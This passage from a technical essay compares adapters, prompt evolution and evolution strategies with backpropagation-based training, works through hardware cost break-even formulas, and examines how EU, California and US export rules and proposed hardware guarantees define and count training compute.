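Training the weights raised the AIME 2024 score by 37 points, while the prompt method raised it by 4. The prompt is still good value at $4, but it can't replace reinforcement learning for a model that starts out weak.

### How much can an adapter or prompt hold?

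The *Internalizer* results let us estimate how much information an adapter carries. On 32 long documents cut to 4,096 tokens, the adapter lowered perplexity from 4.81 to 1.82, which saves about 1.4 bits per token, or 700 bytes per document. At 8,192 tokens the saving was only about 330 bytes, although the adapter had nearly twice the rank. At 16,384 tokens, predictions were much worse with the adapter than without it.

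Lack of space in the adapter can't explain this, since a larger adapter carried less. The hypernetwork had never seen documents longer than 4,096 tokens in training, and it didn't learn a method that works beyond that length. Charakorn and colleagues had more success with long texts. Their hypernetwork, trained on texts of at most 256 tokens, could find a four-digit number in a text of about 40,000. But a four-digit number is only about 13 bits, so the task mostly tests whether the network can ignore the rest of the text.

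A prompt keeps the exact text, but the model has to process that text on every request and hold it in memory. Charakorn and colleagues found that a 128,000-token text needed more than 12 GB of extra memory in the prompt and under 50 MB with an adapter. Evolved prompts are usually much shorter than that, because they contain general advice instead of a record of every attempt.

### Do the gains carry over?

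What a model learns for one problem may not help with the next. When Akyürek and colleagues trained one adapter on all the ARC puzzles together, it solved 24% fewer of them than separate adapters did. On BIG-Bench Hard, a varied set of reasoning tasks, the shared adapter did better than separate ones. Each ARC puzzle has its own rule, so training on one may teach the adapter less about the others.

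Prompts developed with one model can even work on another. Agrawal and colleagues tested prompts that GEPA had developed with Qwen3-8B, unchanged, on GPT-4.1 mini, a larger OpenAI model. Its average score rose by 9.0 points, compared with 12.2 for prompts developed on GPT-4.1 mini itself. A weight update for one model usually can't be applied to another.

Cai and colleagues also argue that prompts avoid the narrowing that weight training can cause. ReTool, which was trained on math, scored 18.3% on a web search test, while the model it started from scored 31.9%. The prompt method did well on both math and web search, but it used separate advice for each. Someone who had trained an adapter could also unload it before a web search, so any change that is easy to remove has this advantage.

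To learn from its attempts, a model also has to recognize what went wrong. On a web search test with 51 questions, advice lowered QwQ-32B's score from 27.5% to 25.5%. Cai and colleagues suggest that the model wasn't capable enough, but the difference is only one question. GEPA's results with an 8-billion-weight model show that a very large model isn't always necessary, at least when the feedback is detailed and the task isn't too hard for the model.

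### Is it training?

A model that takes gradient steps on the current problem is clearly learning while it is being used. The timing is unusual, but the program computes a loss, runs a backward pass and changes the weights. Adapter-writing networks are a less obvious case. They write the adapter without any optimization, but the result is a lasting change to the weights that someone can save, copy and load, like an adapter trained by backpropagation.

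When the changes to a fast-weight layer disappear at the end of the text, "memory" describes them better than "training". The delta rule that makes these changes is a gradient step, but Tandon and colleagues note that the same kind of update becomes linear attention if every gradient is computed at the starting weights instead of the current ones. If every such update counted as training, then reading a prompt with a linear-attention model would count too, and the word would no longer distinguish training from inference.

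Prompt evolution doesn't change the weights, so it isn't training in the sense used so far. But it has the same purpose and works in much the same way. A program tries something, scores it and keeps what works, and the improvement lasts. When a capable model mainly lacks good instructions for a task, prompt evolution can replace reinforcement learning at a fraction of the cost. The ReTool comparison suggests that changing the weights matters much more when the model lacks the skill.

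## When could cheaper inference hardware make up for the extra computation?

Cheaper inference hardware is most likely to make up for the extra computation in reinforcement learning, where evolution strategies (ES) sometimes need no more GPU time than GRPO even without cheaper hardware. Fine-tuning on a small task comes close to breaking even under generous assumptions. Pretraining does not come close, because it needs hundreds of times the computation, while a dollar spent on inference hardware buys perhaps 4 to 16 times as much useful arithmetic as a dollar spent on training hardware.

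### The break-even formula

Let C be the computation that a method without backpropagation needs to reach a given score, divided by what backpropagation needs. Let H be the useful arithmetic that a dollar buys on inference hardware, divided by what it buys on training hardware. The method's cost relative to backpropagation is then

C/H

and the method is cheaper when this is below 1. H is the product of three ratios:

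- The speed ratio is the inference chip's peak operations per second divided by the training chip's, each in the number format it would use.
- The utilization ratio is the share of its peak that the inference chip reaches in practice, divided by the training chip's share.
- The price ratio is the training chip's hourly price divided by the inference chip's.

Suppose an inference chip can do 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, reaches 50% of that and costs $2 an hour. A training chip can do 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second, reaches 40% and costs $3 an hour. The inference chip then does H = 2 × 1.25 × 1.5 = 3.75 times as many operations per dollar. A method that needs 21 times as many operations as backpropagation would cost 21 / 3.75 = 5.6 times as much on the inference chip as backpropagation costs on the training chip.

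H should include only the hardware differences that C doesn't already include. If C is measured in GPU-hours instead of operations, it already includes any difference in utilization, so H should leave that out. If the experiment already ran in 8-bit integers, H should also leave out the gain from using them.

### What the chips offer

Google now makes the TPU 8t for training and the TPU 8i for inference and reinforcement learning, according to Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units*. NAND Research lists 10.1 quadrillion 4-bit operations per second for the 8i and 12.6 quadrillion for the 8t. At equal utilization, the 8i would have to cost less than 80% as much per hour as the 8t to give more arithmetic per dollar.

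The 8i has about 288 GB of memory per chip, compared with 216 GB for the 8t, as calculated from the figures in heise online's *Google introduces two TPUs as alternatives to Nvidia's AI accelerators*. The extra memory helps with generating many long answers at once, but helps less with the matrix products that make up most of a forward pass over existing text.

Google's performance-per-dollar claims don't favor inference either. Google Cloud says the 8i gives 80% more performance per dollar than the previous generation, and Tom's Hardware specifies that this is for large mixture-of-experts models that have to respond quickly. For large-scale training, Google claims the 8t gives up to 2.7 times the performance per dollar of the previous chip, Ironwood, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). These are the manufacturer's figures for different workloads, so their ratio wouldn't give H, but they do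 show that training hardware is getting cheaper too.

Smaller number formats offer a larger gain. Tom's Hardware reports that 4-bit arithmetic doubles the 8t's matrix throughput. If each halving of the number size doubles the speed, 4-bit inference is four times as fast as 16-bit training. But the 8t is a training chip, so backpropagation may get some of this benefit too. If training can run in 8 bits, the advantage of 4-bit inference falls to a factor of two. Four bits may also be too few. SemiAnalysis found that serving models in 4 bits instead of 8 on Nvidia GPUs reduced quality, and rounding could erase the small weight changes that ES tests.

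Prices also vary between chips of the same kind. In SemiAnalysis's tests of 8-bit serving, Google's TPUs delivered up to 50% more performance per dollar than two recent Nvidia GPUs. All of these chips can also train models, so the difference is a reason to compare chips but not to avoid backpropagation.

Higher utilization can't make up for much of the extra computation. The 2021 paper on Megatron-LM, a training program for large GPU clusters, reported training at 52% of peak speed on 3,072 GPUs, so inference at 100% of peak would be less than twice as fast. Inference also needs large batches to get near its peak, because an H100 GPU can do about 300 16-bit operations in the time it takes to read one byte from memory. For a layer 8,192 wide, *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* calculates that ordinary inference needs a batch of 324 tokens to keep the chip busy, while EGGROLL, the paper's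 method of testing many low-rank perturbations at once, needs 352.

Generating text uses hardware much less efficiently than reading text, so a method that scores existing text can get much closer to a chip's peak throughput than one that samples answers.

In the cases below, a moderate advantage means a speed ratio of 2, a utilization ratio of 1.25 and a price ratio of 1.5, as in the example. A generous advantage means ratios of 4, 2 and 2, in the same order, which give an H of 16.

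### Sending scores instead of gradients

A 16-bit gradient for a model with 10 billion weights takes 20 GB. With ES, machines only have to exchange scores, and *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* describes an especially compact way to do it. The copies come in pairs with opposite perturbations, and the system records only which copy in each pair did better, or that they tied. Five results fit in one byte, so a population of 10,000, which has 5,000 pairs, needs 1,000 bytes, plus about 50 bytes of other information.

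The results take up about 1 KB, which is about 19 million times smaller than the 20 GB gradient, and their size doesn't grow with the model. Over a 1-gigabit-per-second link, sending the gradient takes 160 seconds, while sending the results takes about 8 microseconds plus the usual network delay. Even with a separate two-byte score for each copy, the message would be only 20 KB.

Backpropagation can narrow this gap. Training only an adapter with 40 million weights reduces the gradient to 80 MB. Machines can also train separately and combine their results only occasionally. If they exchange 20 GB every 500 steps, they average 40 MB per step. Both amounts are still thousands of times larger than the ES message.

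In return, every machine has to rebuild all the perturbations from their seeds. If each weight gets an independent random number, the 5,000 perturbations of a 10-billion-weight model require 50 trillion numbers per update. At a trillion numbers per second, generating them takes 50 seconds. If each copy processes 1,000 tokens, 100 H100s running at peak speed could evaluate the whole population in 2 seconds, so rebuilding the perturbations would take 25 times as long as the evaluation.

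Low-rank perturbations largely solve this, because they need far fewer random numbers. EGGROLL also never builds the individual perturbation matrices. It multiplies each pair's column of random numbers by the pair's score, then combines all the pairs in a single matrix product.

That product takes about two operations per weight for each pair, the same as running one copy from each pair on one token. In the example, this is 100 trillion operations, which take 0.1 seconds. Every machine computes the whole product but evaluates only its share of the copies, so the overhead is roughly the number of machines divided by twice the number of tokens per copy. With 1,000 tokens per copy, the overhead is 5% for 100 machines and 50% for 1,000 machines. Machines with fast links between them could divide the work and share the result.

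The saving in communication matters most for scattered machines on slow connections. It doesn't reduce C. Inside a data center, where sending gradients is already fast, it would rarely justify a method that needs many times the arithmetic.

### Three cases

The table gives each method's cost relative to backpropagation. The last column assumes an idle GPU at a fortieth of its normal price, an assumption the next part explains.

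| Case | C | Same hardware and price | Moderate advantage | Generous advantage | Idle GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on movie reviews | 21, in operations | 21 | 5.6 | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| Reasoning, if ES matches GRPO in equal time | 1, in GPU time | 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Small language model from scratch | 180, in GPU time | 180 | 120 | 45 | 4.5 |

The figure of 21 for fine-tuning comes from Lang and colleagues' experiments on SST-2, and it is somewhat too low because the zeroth-order models ended up less accurate. Even the generous hardware advantage doesn't quite make up for that much extra computation. But both methods cost little here. By the earlier estimates for a model with 8 billion weights, 20,000 zeroth-order steps take about 20 minutes on one GPU, and 625 backpropagation steps take about a minute. At $3 an hour, that is $1 against 5 cents. Someone who already runs an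 inference service might reasonably pay the extra 95 cents to avoid setting up a trainer.

Reasoning needs a different formula, because GRPO can use the cheaper hardware too. Most of its time goes into sampling, and only the rest has to stay on training hardware. If sampling takes a share s of GRPO's time, the cost of ES relative to GRPO is

C/(s + H(1 − s))

In the run by Iso and colleagues, sampling took 72% of the time (s = 0.72). C here counts GPU time, so the utilization ratio drops out, and H is 3 in the moderate case and 8 in the generous one. ES at least breaks even if it needs no more than about 1.6 times GRPO's GPU time in the moderate case, or 3.0 times in the generous one. When sampling takes 90% of the time, those limits fall to 1.2 and 1.7 because there is less training to replace. Long rollouts therefore weaken the economic case for ES, even though inference hardware is most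 useful for them.

Whether C is 1 depends on the model and the goal. ES has done better against GRPO on recurrent models than on transformers, and better when models are scored over many attempts than on a single answer. If the goal is the best single answer, C is above 1 by an unknown amount, because nobody has measured how much longer ES would have to run to catch up.

Better hardware could do little to reduce the integer model's 180-fold figure for pretraining. That figure counts GPU-hours, and the model already ran in 8-bit integers, so the only remaining gains are a cheaper chip and perhaps a move to 4 bits. Even with both, training would cost 45 times as much as with backpropagation. The gap would probably be wider if the backpropagation baseline had run in 16-bit floating point instead of 32-bit. Chips with their weights wired in can't be used for pretraining, because pretraining has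 to change the weights.

### Idle capacity

Companies buy enough inference hardware for their busiest hours, and much of it sits idle the rest of the time. Ma and colleagues cite a report by the software company Cast AI, which found average GPU utilization of 5% across tens of thousands of computing clusters from January 2025 to April 2026. The clusters belonged to ordinary business customers, so the figure may not hold for large AI companies. A GPU with low utilization may also be unable to take other work, because a model waiting for users still fills its memory.

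Running an otherwise idle GPU that draws 700 watts uses 7 cents of electricity an hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. If renting the GPU would cost $2.80 an hour, using idle time costs one-fortieth as much, before counting cooling and wear. That saving is enough to make fine-tuning with forward passes cheaper than paying for backpropagation, but not enough to do the same for pretraining. Li and Ding's system could run the fine-tuning alongside users' requests with little effect on throughput.

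Chaubard and colleagues' results show that adding many spare GPUs to pretraining may lower the loss only slightly. Their 256-expert model reached a validation loss of 1.94 nats per byte in an estimated 16.8 hours, while the two-expert version reached 1.99 in 17.3 hours. The 256-expert model used about 4,300 GPU-hours instead of 34.6, or 124 times as many, to lower the loss by 0.05.

The main objection to this argument is that an idle GPU can usually run backpropagation too. Ma and colleagues reply that serving systems often lack the memory, fast networks and software that training needs. In their tests, a model with 1.5 billion weights needed 8.5 GB for forward passes and about eight times as much for training. A 24 GB inference card could run that model but couldn't train one with 355 million weights. Their reply is good for pretraining, where every weight has to change, but weaker for fine-tuning,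 because adapters and checkpointing reduce the memory needed. Forward-only methods also suit idle GPUs because idle time can end at short notice, and losing an evaluation wastes little computation.

Using idle machines to assist backpropagation has worked better in pretraining than using them to replace it. Ma and colleagues tested ZO-Curv, their method of estimating curvature with forward passes, with four GPUs training and four others doing the forward passes. It reached a loss of 2.81 in less than half the time of ordinary training on four GPUs. This is an advantage if the extra four GPUs would otherwise be idle, but at the normal price for them, the total cost would have been about the same, and ordinary training on all eight would probably have been about as fast.

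ZO-Curv can also reduce the trainer's computation. With 32 pairs of forward passes per step, a model with 355 million weights reached the same final loss using training batches of 256 texts instead of 512. This roughly halved the trainer's computation per step.

### When more copies stop helping

Cheap hardware is most useful if adding more of it keeps improving the result. In Dailey and colleagues' Sudoku experiment, which used a fixed step size, the gain per update leveled off at about 30 copies. In simplified form, their model of the expected gain is

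αG − α²T/(2N)

where α is the step size, N is the number of copies, G depends on how clearly the scores reveal the slope, and T is the sum of the curvatures. With a fixed step size, more copies shrink only the second term, so the gain can never exceed αG. But if the step size grows in proportion to N, both terms do too, and twice as many copies could give twice the progress. This can't continue forever, because long steps eventually run into curvature along the gradient itself, which the formula leaves out.

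Small models may need more copies than large ones. The smallest Qwen model that Ba and colleagues trained, with 0.5 billion weights, got worse later in training with 8 or 16 copies but kept improving with 32 or 64.

Cho and Han (2026), in *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning*, argue that some of these limits come from how programs process the scores. Fine-tuning on the probability of the right answer can work with one direction, while training on right-or-wrong scores often seems to need about 30. Coarse scores produce ties, which give no information about how to update the model. If two copies each answer one question and independently have a 90% chance of being right, they tie 82% of the time. Cho and Han's formula for the tie rate came within 0.02 of the measured rate on average across 12 setups with Qwen 2.5 models on grade-school math.

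Cho and Han also found that training with two copies can fail when the scores are standardized. Standardizing two scores always turns them into +1 and −1, so a lucky difference of one question changes the model as much as a real difference of fifty. Their results suggest that better scoring could sometimes replace extra hardware, though they don't conclude that two copies are always enough.

In pretraining, larger populations stop helping when each batch contains too little text. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* varied population and batch size and found that a population needs roughly one sequence of text for every 4,096 copies. With only four sequences, about a million copies did no better than 262,144. By this rule, the million-copy run that used 16 sequences per update needed about 256. That probably explains why the last fourfold increase in population helped so little, and a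 larger batch might have used the same hardware better.

### The missing scaling law

A scaling law predicts how a model's loss falls as its size, data or computation grows. No published scaling law compares training from loss values alone with backpropagation for large models, so C is known only for a few small experiments, and it probably isn't constant.

Chaubard and colleagues explain that C could grow with model size because the number of directions has to rise in proportion to the number of weights to keep the noise constant. The computation in each forward pass rises in the same proportion, so a model ten times as large needs 100 times the computation per update, compared with ten times for backpropagation. If this held exactly, a C of 20 for a model with 8 million weights would become 20,000 at 8 billion. A low effective dimension would slow this growth, as it seems to in fine-tuning,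 but nobody has measured how the effective dimension changes with model size in pretraining.

The evidence from larger models is discouraging but limited. Ma and colleagues' simple zeroth-order method did about as badly with 770 million weights as with 355 million, ending at a loss of 8.01, compared with 2.84 for backpropagation. But nobody has tried a large population at that size.

*Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* credits the researcher Andreas Kirsch with finding a log-linear law for the small integer model, in which each tenfold increase in 8-bit operations lowers the loss by about the same amount. Kirsch posted the law informally on social media. It covers one kind of small model and has no matching curve for backpropagation, so it can't be used to calculate a break-even point.

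Extrapolating from the models that Chaubard and colleagues trained shows how uncertain C is. Going from 50 to 100 GPU-hours lowered the undivided model's loss by 0.09 nats per byte and the two-expert model's by 0.11. If every further doubling helped as much, the undivided model would take nearly 5,000 times as long to match the loss that backpropagation reached in 50 GPU-hours, and the two-expert model would take about 300 times as long. Both estimates are probably too low, since the gains from each doubling usually shrink.

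ZO-Curv, which still uses backpropagation, has the widest comparison of model sizes among the experiments here. Extra forward passes stopped helping at about 32 pairs per step for a model with 125 million weights and 256 pairs for one with 355 million. Models with 770 million and 1.5 billion weights were still improving at 512 pairs. Larger models can therefore use more idle hardware for forward passes that supplement backpropagation. A similar experiment without backpropagation, with populations and batches tuned for each model size, would show whether C grows faster than inference gets cheaper.

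## Can rules tell training from inference?

Rules can tell large-scale pretraining from inference, because pretraining takes so much computation and has a recognizable pattern. The distinction is much less clear after pretraining. The EU already counts some forward passes as training, and a definition based on the backward pass would leave out both sampling for reinforcement learning and all of evolution strategies (ES).

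### What the EU counts

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models carry "systemic risk". A model can fall into this group if training it took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. At six operations per weight per token, a model with 100 billion weights reaches that threshold after about 17 trillion tokens.

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), companies measuring a model against the EU AI Act's compute threshold should generally count all computation that contributes to its capabilities, with or without a backward pass. The Act gives pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning as examples.

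Synthetic data is material a model generated for training. If a company generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it has to count the forward passes for all 100. It doesn't have to count the forward passes used to generate publicly available synthetic data, which may be impossible to tell apart from other public data. Purely diagnostic evaluations don't count either. Recomputation in checkpointing is also excluded, so a training step counts as 6N operations per token even if the chip performed 8N.

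The Commission's instructions for counting don't mention reinforcement learning rollouts. The general rule seems to cover them, since every update depends on them, and a discarded rollout is much like a discarded sample. Counting them could push a model over the threshold. Suppose pretraining took 7 × 10²⁴ operations, the reinforcement learning updates took 1 × 10²⁴, and the trainer used one rollout in eight. Generating all the rollouts would then have taken about 2.7 × 10²⁴ operations. The total is 1.07 × 10²⁵ if generating the rollouts counts and 0.8 × 10²⁵ if it doesn't.

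ES clearly counts, because every score is used directly in a weight update. It would count even under the Commission's narrower definition for models without systemic risk, which covers only computation "directly contributing to parameter updates". But one of the Commission's formulas overcounts ES, because it multiplies the number of forward passes by the operations in a forward and backward pass combined. This gives 6N operations per token instead of 2N, far outside the 30% error that the Commission allows. The other formula multiplies the number of chips by their running time, peak speed and utilization, which works for any training method.

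For now, ES fine-tuning uses too little computation for these questions to matter. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training computation. One of the models in the guidelines has 1.54 billion weights and took 1.7 × 10²³ operations to train. Qiu and colleagues' number-puzzle runs used 3 million rollouts. At 1,000 tokens per rollout, such a run on a model of this size would take about 9 × 10¹⁸ operations, roughly a six-thousandth of the limit.

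### What California counts

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025) sets a threshold ten times as high, at 10²⁶ operations. New York and Illinois have also passed laws on the most advanced models, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

California's count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications" by the developer. The legislators didn't specify whether the computation for reinforcement learning includes sampling, but it probably does, because GRPO can't make an update without rollouts. It is less clear whether generating synthetic data counts, because the legislators didn't mention it. Integer operations count as well as floating-point ones, so the wording would cover a much larger version of the 8-bit integer model that *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* trained without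 gradients.

The law does not define training. It defines a model weight as a number "adjusted through training", which suggests that training means changing weights, but the definition is circular.

### What a cloud provider can see

Both thresholds depend on developers counting their own computation. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argue in *Governing Through the Cloud* that cloud providers could keep records and check those counts. Their main example is a now-rescinded US executive order that called for cloud providers to report foreign customers training very capable models. To report these customers, a provider has to recognize training, normally without seeing the customer's code or data.

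Heim and colleagues expect large-scale pretraining to stand out because it uses tens of thousands of AI chips at a fairly constant rate, with regular communication between them and little internet traffic. Providers already collect much of the relevant information for billing and maintenance, and few customers rent enough chips to be of interest. Heim and colleagues estimate that a run of 10²⁶ operations takes around 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34% utilization. At the peak speed the Commission uses for this chip, about 38,000 would be enough, still a very large order.

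Heim and colleagues cite a study in which a program classified AI workloads by model architecture, with ten possible architectures, and was 95% accurate. The study did not test whether the program could tell training from inference. Heim and colleagues add that the test workloads were probably more uniform than real ones, and that wrongly reporting even 5% of cases to a regulator may be too many.

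They think providers can probably recognize large-scale pretraining and large-scale inference, but they don't make the same claim about fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which they put in a separate stage called "enhancement".

A provider can avoid some of this difficulty by counting a customer's operations without classifying them. The total is an upper limit on the size of any training run the customer did with that provider. But running a popular chatbot could also take a great deal of computation without any training, so a high total is only a reason to ask questions.

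### Export rules

A US export rule that took effect in November 2026 is aimed at training but uses a different trigger. According to the summary of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the rule should make it harder for companies from certain countries to train advanced models on US chips. The countries are those under a US arms embargo, including China, plus Macau. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a license is required when a data center abroad provides "significant" computing power to such a company.

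This spares officials from deciding which workloads are training, but the rule presumably also restricts companies that only want to run models on a large scale. Commercial recommender systems, such as those of online stores, are exempt, but this exemption depends on the system's purpose, and a recommender needs both training and inference.

Export rules can also treat chips differently according to what they do well. The US based its 2023 limits mainly on arithmetic speed, and Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market to stay within them. The H20 has about 15% of the H100's 16-bit speed but slightly faster memory, so people often call it an inference chip. Like Apple's Neural Engine, it can still run backpropagation, but it does so slowly for its price. "Inference chip" therefore describes what a chip does cost-effectively. Fast memory also suits sampling, which takes up most of the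 time in reinforcement learning, so a limit on arithmetic speed slows pretraining much more than it does reinforcement learning.

### Limits built into the chip

*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposes chips that would enforce such rules themselves. Each AI chip would sit in a tamper-proof enclosure with a secure processor, and all data and instructions would have to pass through that processor. The design, called FlexHEG, could limit the total operations in a training run, or let an owner prove which training methods a chip had used without revealing the data.

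To enforce a limit on training runs, the secure processor needs a definition of a training run that a program can apply. Petrie and colleagues leave the exact rules for later and make them replaceable. A set number of authorized parties would have to sign each new version, and a chip might stop working if its owner didn't install updates regularly, for example every three months. Replaceable rules are useful when training methods are changing, because a definition written only for backpropagation could become outdated while the chip is still in use.

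Petrie and colleagues also suggest a permanent fallback rule that limits only how many chips can work together. This rule needs no definition of training, but it would also restrict large inference systems. The proposal is still at the research stage. They are confident that some version can be built, but not yet confident that it can be made secure enough at an acceptable cost.

### Three definitions of training

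A rule could define training by the operation (there is a backward pass), by the effect (the weights change), or by the purpose (the work improves a model). A method that uses only forward passes is not training under the first definition but can be under the other two.

| Example | Backward pass? | Do the weights change? | Does it improve a model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling for reinforcement learning | No | Not through sampling itself, only when the trainer sends new ones | Yes |
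| ES fine-tuning | No | Yes | Yes |
| Prompt evolution | No | No | Yes, if the prompt counts as part of the model |

The backward pass is the easiest of these to define precisely, but a rule based on it would miss all three examples. It would also cover work that few people would call training. Researchers run backward passes to study models without changing them, and a model with a memory like that of *Titans* runs a short backward pass whenever it reads text. The rule couldn't just list the operations it covers, because a backward pass consists mostly of the same matrix products as inference.

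A definition based on changes to the weights correctly classifies ES as training. It would have to count changes to adapters, since Li and Ding's system can train an adapter while the base weights stay fixed. It would also have to exclude temporary changes, such as those in fast-weight layers, and routine ones, such as rounding a finished model to 8 bits.

However, a threshold applies to an amount of computation, and a change in the weights doesn't determine which computation to count. For reinforcement learning, a rule could count only the trainer's computation or all the computation that led to the new weights. The second approach includes the computation used to generate rollouts and any private synthetic data, which is close to what the Commission does.

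The Commission's general rule depends mostly on the purpose of a computation. This gives it the broadest coverage, but the computation alone doesn't reveal its purpose. A company may train next month on an answer its model gives a customer today, and the forward passes are the same whether it does or not. Evaluation has the same problem. Testing a prompt is diagnostic if the tester only wants to know the score, but GEPA, the prompt-evolution method, uses the score to choose which prompts to keep. An outsider would need the company's records to tell the difference.

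The EU's wording, which refers to methods meant to improve "the capabilities of the model prior to deployment", is hardest to apply to prompt evolution. A developer who evolves a prompt and ships it with the model might be using such a method, but a customer who evolves one later probably isn't. Whether the compute is counted makes little difference at present, because GEPA's runs used at most about 7,000 rollouts.

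The best threshold seems to be one that counts all the computation behind any lasting change to the weights. This includes reinforcement learning and ES but excludes ordinary use. Someone still has to trace which forward passes contributed to the change, but that is easier than judging what each one was for.

### Does more inference make thresholds less useful?

Even a perfect count of training computation would be a poor guide to risk if models gained most of their abilities during use. Toby Ord, a philosopher at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, raised this problem in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025). His rule of thumb is that increasing inference on a task tenfold helps about as much as increasing pretraining fivefold. By this rule, a model trained with 10²⁴ operations and run with 10,000 times the usual inference would perform like one trained with nearly 10²⁷.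 Its training computation would be below both the EU's and California's thresholds, but it would have the abilities of a model well above them.

Ord acknowledged that many ways of using extra inference stop helping at some point, though companies were quickly finding better ones. Eight months later, in a revised version titled *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, Ord (2025) wrote that this trend could "complicate" thresholds. A heading in the earlier essay had referred to "breaking" them.

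Adding inference to the threshold would complicate the rules. Ord points out that the present rules try to identify dangerous models, while a rule that counted inference in use would depend on what each user did with a model. Ord suggests a lower training threshold, such as 10²⁴ operations, for models also trained to use long reasoning. The rule would still depend on the model rather than its use, but regulators would have to decide which kinds of later training qualify.

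The experiments on learning during use partly support Ord. GEPA improved models considerably without changing their weights, so a count of training computation would miss those gains. But prompts improved an initially weak model much less than reinforcement learning did, so training computation is still some indication of what a model can do, however cleverly people use it.

Ord also discusses inference during training, which is a smaller problem for thresholds if the rules count it. The Go program AlphaGo Zero is an extreme example. It played against itself, calling its network thousands of times to choose each move, and then trained the network to predict the moves this search favored. With 1,000 calls per move and one training step on each position, inference would make up over 99% of the arithmetic, and a rule that counted only the training steps would miss it. Under the Commission's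 rule for private synthetic data, all of that inference would count for a language model trained this way.

Heim and colleagues' position is strongest for pretraining, where backpropagation is so much more efficient than forward-only methods that anyone training a large model has every reason to use it, on a large, tightly connected cluster. Their position fits reinforcement learning less well. The volunteers in INTELLECT-2 did nothing but inference, and their work was part of training only because of how the trainer used the results.

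California will have to revisit these questions by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, when its Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definition of a frontier model. The state has told the department to prefer definitions that are simple, that developers can apply before training begins, and that outsiders can verify. Counting rollouts makes all three harder to achieve. A developer can plan the size of a pretraining run, but may not know how many rollouts it will have to generate and discard until the model has started to learn.
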